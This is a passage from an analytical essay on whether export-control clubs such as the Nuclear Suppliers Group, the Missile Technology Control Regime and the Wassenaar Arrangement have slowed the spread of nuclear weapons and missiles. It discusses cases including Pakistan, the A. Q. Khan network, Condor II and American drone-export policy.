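A country also has to find a penalty worth imposing. Punishing a seller after the sale doesn't undo the harm and may damage a useful relationship. The United States was a demanding enforcer of CoCom's rules but also one of the main countries seeking exceptions to them. It accounted for 500 of the 1,035 exceptions the committee approved in 1978, largely because American firms led the world in computers. That July, President Carter refused to let an American company sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the following April,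 but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

The United States was the only CoCom member that claimed authority over goods after they had left its territory, so a French company needed American permission to resell American parts. Some allies saw this as an infringement of their sovereignty, and some suspected that the US government delayed answering their requests to help its own exporters. European governments also objected to the Toshiba sanctions, since Japan and Norway had jurisdiction over the companies and had already punished them.

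In June 1982 the United States tried to stop European firms from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told the firms to honour their contracts, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions in November. When allies refuse to accept a penalty, the sanctioning country may have to choose between backing down and a wider quarrel.

Pressure on suppliers also gives buyers a reason to make the goods themselves, and American pressure on makers of chipmaking equipment carries the same risk today. India began developing its own hydrogen engine after Russia withheld the technology, and first flew one successfully in January 2014. The pressure on Russia may have delayed India by many years, but it did not prevent India from obtaining the engine.

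A buyer can later become a supplier. Pakistan built its centrifuges with parts from Western firms and was then the source of the enrichment technology that reached Iran and North Korea. Its government blamed a rogue network run by the scientist A. Q. Khan, though many experts doubt that officials were unaware of it. Gheorghe takes the Iranian and North Korean cases as a sign of the club's strength, since both countries had to go outside it. But they also show that the great powers' hold over the established suppliers is of little use once a new one appears.

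## Whether the Nuclear Suppliers Group slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has the longest record of any export-control club, but its members didn't agree on most of its important rules until 1992, seventeen years after they first met. Pakistan built its enrichment plant before 1992 and Libya tried to build one afterward, so the group's effect should be judged separately for each period.

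### The unfinished rules of the 1970s

Under the guidelines that the first seven suppliers drafted in 1975, a buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods in a nuclear explosive, to guard them, and to accept limits on passing them to anyone else. It could not use an imported plant to enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent without the supplier's permission (power reactors usually need less than 5 per cent, and bombs typically around 90). The suppliers also promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

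The members drew up a "trigger list" of specialised nuclear equipment, so called because selling anything on it triggered inspection by the IAEA. They disagreed about how far the inspection should reach. If it covered only the imported item, a buyer could allow inspectors into its imported reactor while making bomb material in one it had built itself. Full-scope safeguards close this gap by covering every nuclear site in the country.

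According to Stewart, British officials believed in 1975 that four of the seven governments supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would go along if France did. The officials considered an alternative "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled inspected material would also be open to inspection. They hoped France would dislike this almost as much and settle for a compromise in which only the most sensitive exports would require full-scope safeguards. The guidelines France accepted that November included none of these measures.

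The suppliers stopped holding full meetings after September 1977, partly because American priorities had changed. President Carter, who took office that year, cared most about reprocessing and set up an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of the policy, later told Stewart that the study had sidelined the question of full-scope safeguards. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting, but France objected because it expected developing countries to think that the suppliers were ganging up on them again.

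In 1981 Britain tried to get centrifuge components controlled through the Zangger Committee. The committee was easier to defend against the charge of being a cartel than the suppliers' group, because it had more members and took its authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it could only interpret the treaty's phrase about equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, so the resulting controls were narrow, and Pakistan was mostly buying ordinary industrial goods. This is a point in favour of informality, since the treaty-based committee could not easily take up a problem that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen.

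### Iraq and the rules of 1992

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that it had been working on gas centrifuges and on calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically and that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned.

The group reconvened in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991, and the new inspections in Iraq began only in May. These dates complicate Stewart's view that the group reconvened mainly because Iraq's programme had been discovered. Carlton Thorne, the American who chaired the group's talks on dual-use goods, said that the problem was not suddenly discovered because of Iraq, and gave the war much of the credit for the early agreement. His account seems closer to the truth, because governments already knew about the gap in controls, and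 the war and then the inspectors' findings made it embarrassing to leave it open.

After the Hague meeting, a working group met four times in nine months and agreed on rules for dual-use goods by February 1992. The members adopted the rules in Warsaw that April, together with the full-scope safeguards condition, about thirteen months after the Hague meeting.

They could move this fast because France had changed its mind. By March 1991 it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1992. Once every member belonged to the treaty, the new condition no longer threatened trade among members. The United States and Germany already applied it on their own. The club remained informal, but it relied on a treaty to tighten its rules. If France had stayed outside the treaty, the second shock might have produced no more than the first one did.

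The members have added to the rules several times since then.

| Year | Change | Gap it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Guidelines and trigger list published | Exports that carried no inspection |
| 1992 | Dual-use list, shared refusals, full-scope safeguards | Industrial goods; uninspected sites in the buyer's country |
| 1994 | Supplier must be satisfied that a sale will not aid proliferation | Treaty parties that cheat |
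| 2004 | Catch-all control | Goods on no list |
| 2005 | Procedure for suspending sales to countries that break safeguards agreements | Buyers caught cheating after a sale |

None of this added binding obligations, inspectors or penalties. Even under the 2005 procedure, each government decides for itself whether to suspend its sales. A speaker at a New York seminar raised a more formal option, asking why members did not move all the group's functions into the IAEA (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1999).

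The 1992 rules also had gaps. Members could honour existing contracts, though they were supposed to bring those contracts into line with the rules, and could make some exceptions on safety grounds. They could not agree on anything firmer than restraint for enrichment and reprocessing technology, a subject that Stewart notes stayed on the agenda for much of the next two decades. Notifications of refused exports travelled so slowly that members moved to a computerised system after a meeting in Madrid in 1994.

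### Adoption and refusal

The group has done well at getting states to adopt export controls. Most members already required full-scope safeguards in some form before 1992, but British officials complained that the terms varied and that implementation was patchy. The Warsaw decision gave members a common standard. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes regulations on nuclear and dual-use exports that Beijing had issued since the 1990s, some of them before it joined in 2004. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and Turkey also have control systems with catch-all provisions. It found that Egypt, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which are outside the group, had yet to establish adequate systems.

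Refusals are harder to judge because few people outside governments see the export applications. India is the best public case. After 1992 most suppliers would not sell it reactors or fuel because it refused full-scope safeguards, and by the mid-2000s its reactors were running well below capacity because they lacked uranium. Companies in Canada and other Western countries were willing to sell to India, and did once the rule changed, so the group's members had been giving up business.

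Russia was the main exception. Stewart reports that other members were already worried in 1994 that Russia was breaking the new commitments by supplying India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant. Russia's fuel shipments to Tarapur followed in 2001.

### How much time the controls bought

The political scientist Lisa Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that supply controls slow weapons programmes, an effect she describes as secondary. On this view, a programme that eventually succeeds does not prove that the controls failed, because it might have succeeded much earlier without them.

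It is hard to tell why a programme was slow. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, separated the stage a programme has reached from its government's decisions to speed it up or slow it down. Leaders usually make such decisions in secret, and the results appear years later. Koch identified these decisions in every known weapons programme and used event-history models, which estimate how likely an event is in a given year under different conditions.

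Governments with weak civilian control over the military were less likely to speed up their programmes, and those with more independent nuclear agencies were more likely to do so. The pace of a programme therefore depends partly on domestic politics, so a long gap between two milestones could have nothing to do with export controls.

Koch's timeline for Pakistan is useful when set beside what the suppliers were doing.

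| Year | Pakistan's programme | The suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Decides to start | No group yet |
| 1975 | Decides to speed up | First meetings in London |
| 1977 | Decides to speed up again | France cancels reprocessing plant; full meetings end |
| 1983 | Produces highly enriched uranium | No meetings |
| 1986 | Tests a device without bomb-grade material | No meetings |
| 1989 | Has a bomb that aircraft can deliver; decides to slow down | No meetings |
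| 1998 | Tests nuclear weapons | Dual-use controls in their seventh year |

The 26 years between the start of Pakistan's weapons programme and its first test are a poor measure of how much export controls delayed it, because Pakistan had a usable bomb after 17. Koch attributes the programme's slowdown in 1989 to its leaders' judgement that they had enough to deter an attack, and possibly to a wish to reassure the United States. The group had no dual-use list during those 17 years. Individual governments stopped some exports, but Stewart describes their controls as slow and uneven.

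The plutonium route is better evidence of delay. France cancelled the reprocessing plant in 1977, and Pakistan began producing plutonium only about two decades later, according to Koch's timeline. Only part of this delay was due to the refusal, because Pakistan already had uranium bombs and was in less of a hurry. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025), Pakistan now has four plutonium production reactors and could have around 200 warheads by the late 2020s.

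### Kemp's centrifuges

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks that technology controls can no longer prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he traced centrifuge development in twenty countries, drew on declassified American and British studies, and concluded that nearly any state could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that suppliers could control.

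In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp said that more than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently. He had spoken to the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He thought the barrier to building them disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering tools improved. Most of the countries that succeeded, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb, so he would concentrate on why governments want one.

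But a country with a working centrifuge still has to get many of them running together and then design a bomb. Several of Kemp's successes were also industrial economies with good engineers, so they are a poor guide to how Libya would have managed. A country's ability to do without imports also does not show how much sooner it would have finished with them.

Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, disagree with Kemp about Pakistan. They say its industry was too weak to develop centrifuges or weapons without extensive foreign help, and that in 2006 the programme still depended on imported spare parts and special materials. Pakistan's record cannot settle the disagreement, because a government that can easily buy a part has little reason to find out whether it could have made it.

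Export controls can delay a weapons programme even if it eventually succeeds. Suppose a programme takes 8 years if the government can buy whatever it wants and 15 years if it can't. Each year, a coup, a war or a deal with the United States might end it.

| Chance each year that the programme ends | Chance of finishing an 8-year programme | Chance of finishing a 15-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 86% |
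| 5% | 66% | 46% |

Every programme that keeps going succeeds, as Kemp would expect, but a seven-year delay cuts the chance of finishing by 20 percentage points for a fragile programme and by only 6 for a secure one. Controls would do most against less committed or less stable governments, and least against a government like Pakistan's, which had lost a war to India in 1971 and saw nuclear weapons as essential to its survival.

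Kemp's argument therefore fits countries with competent research organisations that chose the simple centrifuge, while the argument for delay fits countries that needed to buy most of what they used. Both apply to the weakest programmes. Kemp names Libya and possibly Iraq as cases where the state's own institutions held the work back, and he accepts that technology controls can make such problems worse. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he objects that policymakers rely too heavily on these controls.

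Imports also reveal secret programmes. Kemp stresses that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect, yet Britain worked out from Pakistan's attempts to buy inverters that the country was enriching uranium. If controls lead a government to make everything at home, its suppliers lose that warning.

The group also shares credit for the slowdown with American sanctions. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that sanctions since the late 1970s had deterred governments from starting programmes but had not stopped those already under way. Governments that depended on American trade or protection had too much to lose. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible at about the time the suppliers published their guidelines, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Miller's explanation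 better fits the governments that never started, since a control list mostly hinders programmes that already exist.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme, acquired sensitive information in Europe in the 1970s and built a network of businessmen and front companies there to buy parts. The network later began selling as well. By the late 1990s, according to Albright and Hinderstein, it offered "one-stop shopping" for centrifuges, the means to make more of them, and weapon designs.

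Iran became the A.Q. Khan network's first major customer in 1987, when it received centrifuge drawings and sample machines. In the mid-1990s it reportedly received two containers of used centrifuges that Pakistan no longer wanted, along with drawings of a more advanced model. Albright and Hinderstein judge that even drawings and a few components let Iran skip many difficult research steps. In late 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq similar help, but the Iraqis suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which they said never came.

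The network's largest order came from Libya, after the 1992 rules were in force. Libya wanted 10,000 advanced centrifuges, each with about 100 different components, so the order required roughly a million parts. The finished plant could have made enough uranium for more than ten bombs a year. The network had parts made outside Pakistan, in Malaysia among other places, and used Dubai as a transit point. It also sent Libya a workshop for making more centrifuges, with machine tools and furnaces mostly from Europe, particularly from or through Spain and Italy. Some of this equipment was not on the group's dual-use list but was good enough because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions.

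Blackford (2005) attributed the network's activities in Malaysia and South Africa partly to uneven implementation, too few participating countries, and the absence of checks on dual-use exports. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but South Africa was a member, so wider membership would not have been enough without better enforcement.

Still, the controls may have made Libya's order slower and more cumbersome than an open purchase. Libya bought its first centrifuges in 1997, but when it gave up its programme in December 2003, it did not have the parts to assemble a single complete centrifuge of the advanced type. The missing parts included rotor tubes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy whose export suppliers control. The network might have delivered them a year later, so this is only weak evidence that the list caused the shortage.

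Intelligence agencies, not licensing officers, broke up Khan's network. In October 2003, American and British agencies had the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, diverted to Italy. They had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but Washington had other priorities in Pakistan and an incomplete picture of his sales. Pakistan arrested him in February 2004, and he confessed to supplying Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's catch-all control, adopted the same year, can cover unlisted equipment like Libya's.

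### The exemption for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would resume nuclear trade with India, which had tested weapons in 1974 and 1998 and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress changed US law in 2006 to make this possible, according to NTI. The remaining obstacle was the Nuclear Suppliers Group's requirement for full-scope safeguards, which the group could waive for India only by consensus.

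The first meeting on the proposed exemption for India, in August 2008, ended without agreement. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that wanted conditions, including an end to trade if India tested again. The Americans returned in September with a revised text, and senior officials telephoned the governments that were holding out. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly repeated its promise not to resume testing, and the members adopted the exemption the next day. American influence decided the outcome. The consensus rule allowed any member to block the exemption, but a small country that did so would have had to defy Washington and New Delhi more or less alone.

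The exemption allows members to sell India listed and dual-use goods for civilian sites under IAEA inspection. India agreed to separate its civilian sites from its military ones, follow the group's guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and work towards a treaty to end production of bomb material. Members report the sales they approve. If there is a problem, they can call a meeting, a much weaker measure than the automatic cut-off the objectors had wanted.

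The Carnegie Endowment (2013) argues that by exempting India from its trade rules, the group broke the link that suppliers had made in the 1990s between the group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had given up the bomb to qualify for nuclear trade could now see India get the trade and keep the bomb. Critics also warned that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. Supporters replied that India already had weapons, and that inspecting some of its reactors was better than inspecting almost none.

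The exemption created no new nuclear-armed state, but it weakened the rule and other governments' reasons for following it. Because there was no treaty to amend, members could tighten their conditions in thirteen months and also make a large exception in about three years.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

China has supplied reactors to Pakistan without asking the group for an exemption. When it joined in 2004, it had already built one power reactor at Chashma, in the Punjab, and had agreed to build a second, which the exception for existing contracts arguably covered. It later agreed to build a third and a fourth, and said its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States disagreed, since Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards. Nobody in the group has the authority to decide what an old agreement covers, and China went ahead. It has since built two larger reactors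 near Karachi, and work on a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

IAEA inspectors visit all the reactors China sold Pakistan, so they are not an easy source of bomb material. The sales are more a failure to get China to adopt the group's rules and refuse exports than a failure to slow the spread of weapons. They also show the limits of supplier power when the seller is a great power. American pressure stopped France from selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but it did not stop China from selling reactors.

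### The group in 2025 and 2026

The group marked its fiftieth anniversary at its 2025 plenary in Cape Town and posted an updated dual-use list that July. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia's war in Ukraine continued to disrupt all four export-control clubs in 2025, but that they still made incremental updates to their control lists. The group also operated through the Cold War, when, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), hostility never threatened its effectiveness because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on most proliferation questions.

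According to slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), the group now publishes changes on its website after each annual plenary and sends a consolidated version to the IAEA every three years.

Members have argued about whether to admit buyers such as India almost from the start. They discussed it in November 1975 without reaching a decision, and in 1991 a Russian diplomat suggested that a revived group should include major customers, including India. Today the group asks members to consider whether an applicant belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of several regional treaties, or an "equivalent" agreement. Because this is not a strict condition, supporters of India's admission have some room to argue their case.

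India and Pakistan are rivals, and each has a powerful friend inside the group. If India joined first, it could veto Pakistan. India is still collecting endorsements one government at a time, and India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reported the latest in June 2026. The exemption lets India trade while it waits, but India still has no vote on the group's rules. *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026) reported that in July 2026 India secured a supply from Australia, which has some of the world's largest reserves.

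## Whether the Missile Technology Control Regime slowed the spread of missiles

When seven governments announced the MTCR in April 1987, it had no treaty or inspectors to rely on, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group had a treaty and the IAEA's inspectors. The MTCR's record is therefore a better test of what an informal club can do alone.

*A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga 1994) lists the events that had worried Washington: South Korea's ballistic missile test in 1978, Iraq's attempt to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India's satellite launcher in 1980 and a German firm's rocket test in Libya in 1981. By Karp's count, more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry. Many of them needed parts and know-how from a few industrial countries, so these suppliers had a chance to slow their progress.

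### Condor II

Condor II was an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. Argentina called it a satellite launcher. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, reports that by July 1988 American intelligence believed the project was meant to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

Much of the technology came from firms in member countries. In the winter of 1987–88, less than a year after the regime was announced, news emerged that many West European firms were supplying equipment and expertise, although several of their governments had just promised to control such exports. MBB, a large West German aerospace company, had helped Argentina with an earlier, smaller Condor. Consen, a group of companies run largely by former MBB engineers, managed much of the work on the larger one. Suppliers in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined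 the regime, also took part.

Some analysts blamed the regime's shortcomings on the lack of a body like the IAEA to check how members applied the rules. Bowen thinks the founders could not realistically have created one, because they were negotiating a voluntary arrangement in secret.

Members discussed Condor II at their first policy meeting, in Rome in September 1988, and the United States pressed Italy and West Germany to tighten export systems that had favoured sales over control. Sweden joined in 1991 and Switzerland in 1992. The best-known interception took place in the United States. In June 1988 customs agents arrested Abdelkader Helmy, a rocket engineer in California, for trying to smuggle carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite used in rocket nozzles and warheads, to Egypt. A criminal investigation caught him, so the case is better evidence of American policing than of cooperation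 among suppliers.

Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990 and joined the regime three years later. Bowen attributes the decision largely to the members' embargo and to American diplomatic pressure. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, in Arms Control Today, gives more weight to other causes, which differed by country:

- Argentina had changed politically and was on better terms with its neighbours.
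- Egypt had a "cold peace" with Israel and about $2 billion a year in American aid to protect.
- Iraq left to pursue an ambitious missile programme of its own, which ended only after a war and years of UN inspections.

Iraq's departure is the weakest case for the regime's effectiveness, but even there the embargo probably mattered. Iraq wanted a modern missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres, but in the 1991 Gulf War it had to use modified Scuds, a Soviet design with much older technology than Condor II.

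### Other programmes that ended

*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector 2018) lists nine successes for diplomacy based on the regime's standards, beginning with Condor II. Spector concedes that outside events contributed to virtually all of them. In his view, the regime made missile non-proliferation a recognised goal, so diplomats were ready when a government changed or a war ended.

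| Country | Outcome | What else was at work |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Gave up a satellite launcher with military potential, 1990 | American argument that launchers lose money |
| Brazil | Ended two missile programmes, early 1990s | President Collor wanted better relations with Washington |
| South Africa | Ended its missile and launcher programmes, 1993–94 | Political change at home; the launcher could not pay its way |
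| Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia | Scrapped their larger missiles, 1990s and early 2000s | Soviet collapse; wish to join Western institutions |
| Libya | Agreed to scrap its larger missiles, 2003 | Wish to end its isolation; some missiles remained until after 2011 |

Two other items on Spector's list don't belong there. One is China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan. Karp writes that China delivered M-11s in 1992 and 1993, and Bowen describes Chinese help with a Pakistani factory for making them. The other is South Korea's 2001 agreement with the United States to keep the range of its missiles below 300 kilometres. South Korea had been under a 180-kilometre limit since 1979, so the agreement that brought it into the regime let it build longer-range missiles.

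In Brazil's case, the controls worked, but members applied them unevenly. The Cato Institute describes how the French government let a French firm sell guidance systems for Brazilian missiles, over American and British protests. Later, the administration of George H. W. Bush persuaded France not to transfer rocket engine technology to Brazil or India, although France had argued that the regime should not block peaceful space projects. The administration then let Brazil send rocket casings to the United States for heat treatment, and returned seven of them. The Pentagon considered this a clear violation of American policy, while the State Department thought a refusal would weaken Brazil's president, Fernando Collor.

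By 1993, according to Bowen, the embargo had nearly halted Brazil's satellite launcher program. Brazil gave up its military missiles, passed an export-control law and joined the regime in 1995. It was allowed to keep the launcher and buy parts for it from other members. Critics in Congress thought this kind of bargain was turning the regime into a "missile supermarket". Karp defends such deals as the reason the regime grew. Unlike an embargo, a club can offer them as an incentive, but they only appeal to countries that value Western technology more than the missile.

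### How much the regime slowed things down

In the late 1980s, roughly a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles. By 2012, Karp could name four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and Pakistan. He doesn't give the regime all the credit, because the Cold War had also ended and wars between states had become rarer.

Comparing countries that started early with those that started late is more useful than the overall count. Bowen cites Karp's observation from the 1990s that the programmes of Iran, Iraq and North Korea had mostly not got beyond technology from two Soviet missiles of the 1950s and 1960s, the Scud and the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile. Only Brazil, India and Israel had gone further, and all three had received Western help for years before the regime cut it off. This is what we would expect if access to Western suppliers made a big difference. But India and Israel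 also had stronger scientific establishments than most of the others, which may explain some of their progress.

A paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, based on conversations with people in the missile programmes of China, India, Ukraine and Russia, also concluded that controls had delayed or blocked a range of technologies or raised their cost. One Chinese official said that "our lab does not get the US technology we want". Engineers are the people most likely to know which parts they were missing, though they may also like to blame foreigners for delays.

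The only attempt to measure the effect across all countries seems to be a student paper from the University of Pennsylvania. In *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime*, Knox (2017) compiled data on every country's ballistic missiles as of May 2017 and traced how missiles had spread globally and by region. He concluded that the regime had slowed the spread and had kept new missile powers to fairly basic designs. He also found that the regime was weakened because most of the Middle East is outside it, imported missiles help countries start making their own, and some members have undermined the rules.

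Knox's result is plausible, but a slower rate is weak evidence by itself that the regime worked. Suppose 30 countries want ballistic missiles, and each year every country still without them has a 10 per cent chance of getting some. About 20 would succeed in the first decade and about 7 in the second, only because fewer countries would be left to succeed, even though getting missiles had become no harder. The Cold War also ended two years after the regime began, so comparing the years before and after 1987 mixes the effects of both. Data on ballistic missiles also can't show whether countries switched to cruise missiles, as Sidhu says Taiwan and South Korea did. And the data end two months before July 2017, when North Korea tested an intercontinental missile, which is not a basic design.

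The regime is weakest on cruise missiles, which are in effect small pilotless aircraft, so makers can use parts from the ordinary aviation trade. Bowen cites an estimate from the 1990s that more than 70 countries together had over 75,000 anti-ship cruise missiles, many of which could be adapted to hit targets on land. The think tank CNAS judged in *Drones aren't missiles, so don't regulate them like they are* (2017) that the regime had slowed the spread of long-range ballistic missiles but that cruise missiles had been difficult to contain.

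### Suppliers outside the regime

The regime's founders left out the two countries that were selling complete missiles. The Soviet Union had sold Scuds to Arab governments throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and China's sale of missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres to Saudi Arabia became public in 1988. Karp says the negotiators had already given up on stopping the further spread of Scuds, which about a dozen countries owned, and wrote the rules to avoid the problem. Much of the later spread of missiles started from the Scud.

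North Korea sold Scuds and the means of making them to Iran and Syria, and supplied the larger Nodong to Iran and Pakistan. The United States imposed sanctions several times, but they had little effect on a country that needed the money and traded so little with the West. North Korea's missile exports did fall sharply after the early 1990s. Joshua Pollack, whose study Karp cites, thinks this was mainly because fewer countries wanted to buy.

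China has repeatedly promised restraint. It disputed whether the guidelines covered the M-11, since the missile's advertised range was 280 kilometres. The United States replied that payload could be traded for range, so with a smaller warhead the M-11 could carry more than 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. China accepted that method of calculation in 1994, but its companies continued to supply missile parts and technology to Iran and Pakistan, among others. According to Spector, American officials tend to blame weak enforcement across a huge volume of trade rather than deliberate policy, though he finds that explanation incomplete after so many years.

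Joining the regime hasn't reliably stopped leaks. Late in 1995, the year Russia joined, authorities in Jordan intercepted gyroscopes from Russian submarine missiles on their way to Iraq. Russia had promised in 1993 to send India rocket engines without the technology to make them, but Bowen cites testimony to the US Senate that 60 to 80 per cent of the technology transfers went ahead anyway. According to Sidhu, Iraq's 2002 declaration to the UN named nine American companies, seven British and one French as suppliers of missile technology.

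Sidhu calls the regime's achievements in limiting weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best and dubious at worst". The Hudson Institute cites a report for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff which found that the regime had not achieved its core purpose. Spector, by contrast, sees about a dozen difficult countries and says the great majority of the world's countries have neither large missiles nor weapons of mass destruction.

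The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about how many more countries would have acquired missiles without the regime. The cases suggest that it slowed programmes that needed Western parts and whose governments wanted something from the West. It did much less to slow those of Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, which could supply one another or buy from China.

Legally binding rules have not done obviously better against North Korea and Iran. The UN Security Council used the MTCR's list to define which missile goods states may not send to North Korea, and required its approval for most such transfers to Iran. These rules left governments much less discretion than the regime does, and the ones on North Korea also required states to inspect cargo. Spector found that both countries' missiles still steadily improved, partly because they were secretly working together. The Fondation pour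 la Recherche Stratégique's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) reports that by 2025 Iran had missiles with a range of 2,000 kilometres and had passed missile technology to armed groups in Lebanon, Yemen, Iraq, Gaza and Syria.

### Large drones

The regime's guidelines covered drones from the start, including those built for reconnaissance. This was a minor constraint on its members in 1987, but by the 2010s many governments wanted large armed drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper was far above the threshold for the strictest category, so exports of it were subject to the presumption of denial.

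The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement. It gave the other members a white paper in 2017 and a formal proposal in March 2018 that would have moved drones below a certain speed into the more lenient category. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) quotes an American official saying that Washington repeatedly adjusted the proposal to meet partners' concerns. After three years without agreement, the United States reclassified slower drones on its own in July 2020.

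*The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020), the State Department's official explanation of the policy, was subtitled "Responsibly Implementing the MTCR's 'Presumption of Denial'", so the government was presenting the change as a way of applying the rule. The Biden administration kept the policy and loosened American practice further in January 2025.

On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of "manned fighter aircraft". The guidelines exempt manned aircraft but expressly cover drones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department had told Congress the change would help by "opening new markets for the U.S." The department also said the regime "remains an important component of U.S. national security policy". According to Al-Monitor (2025), the immediate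 effect was to clear the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. A sale of that size is hard to describe as one of the "rare occasions" on which the guidelines allow such exports.

The commercial case for the change is that buyers bought from other suppliers. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China and the United Arab Emirates, which are not members, had exported drones in the strictest category, though an Emirati official denied that his country made or exported any. In the two-supplier example, a country that expects its rival to sell does better by selling too. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* adds that Chinese drones come without the conditions on use that the United States attaches, so an American refusal may leave the buyer with fewer restrictions than an American sale would.

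But part of that case is overstated. CSIS and the Washington Institute (2025) both name Turkey among the countries that filled the gap, and Turkey has been a member since 1997. Its best-known export, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms, well below the 500-kilogram threshold, so Turkey could sell it without facing the presumption of denial. The United States therefore lost some sales to a smaller drone that the presumption did not cover. The regime was also not the only obstacle to American sales. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that Washington withheld large drones from Ukraine because it feared that Russia might capture the technology.

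The flexible reading saved some parts of the regime but not others. The list is intact and the United States is still a member. Had the rule been in a treaty, the United States would have had to persuade the other parties to change it, break it or withdraw openly, as it did from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But the presumption of denial no longer has much influence on American drone sales, and the other members got nothing in return for losing that restraint.

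The greater danger is that governments will apply the same reasoning to missiles. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise relaxing it for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. CSIS now recommends that the United States adopt a presumption of approval for missile sales to close allies and help allies such as Japan and Australia manufacture missiles, despite the regime's ban on exporting production facilities. It argues that missiles have become ordinary weapons and that well-armed allies have less reason to want nuclear weapons. A bill in Congress would drop the presumption of denial for NATO members and other close allies.

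### The regime in 2025 and 2026

The regime has admitted only three members since 1998: South Korea, Bulgaria and India. Its technical work is still its best feature. Alberque and Wright say the small membership lets experts discuss missile technology in great detail, and other bodies with stricter rules use the resulting control list. But the Arms Control Association points out that even procedural votes require consensus.

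Russia, a member of the regime, now buys missile capabilities from countries the regime was trying to contain. CSIS notes that Iran and North Korea have both supplied it for its war in Ukraine. The regime's guidelines cover what members export, so they don't restrict what members buy. The UN embargo on North Korean arms does forbid Russia's purchases from North Korea, but Russia has ignored it despite having voted for it.

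The United States is also loosening controls on smaller drones. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* eased the rules for certain civil drones, and a final rule followed on 13 August. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, one reason was that suppliers around the world now sold items the government had once treated as sensitive.

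## How the Wassenaar Arrangement copes with uneven licensing and a blocking member

The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves more to its members than the nuclear and missile clubs do. It has no presumption of denial, and a government that allows a sale another member has refused need only report it afterwards. The club can therefore restrain exports only if its 42 members interpret the control list in roughly the same way and keep adding new technologies to it. Members' licensing has never been quite consistent, and since 2022 Russia has blocked several of the additions that the others most wanted.

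### Three allies selling to China

*Beyond Economics and Security* (Pryor 2016) compares how the United States, Britain and Japan handled sensitive exports to China. All three belong to all four clubs, have experienced licensing offices and are close allies, so if any members apply the lists alike, these three should.

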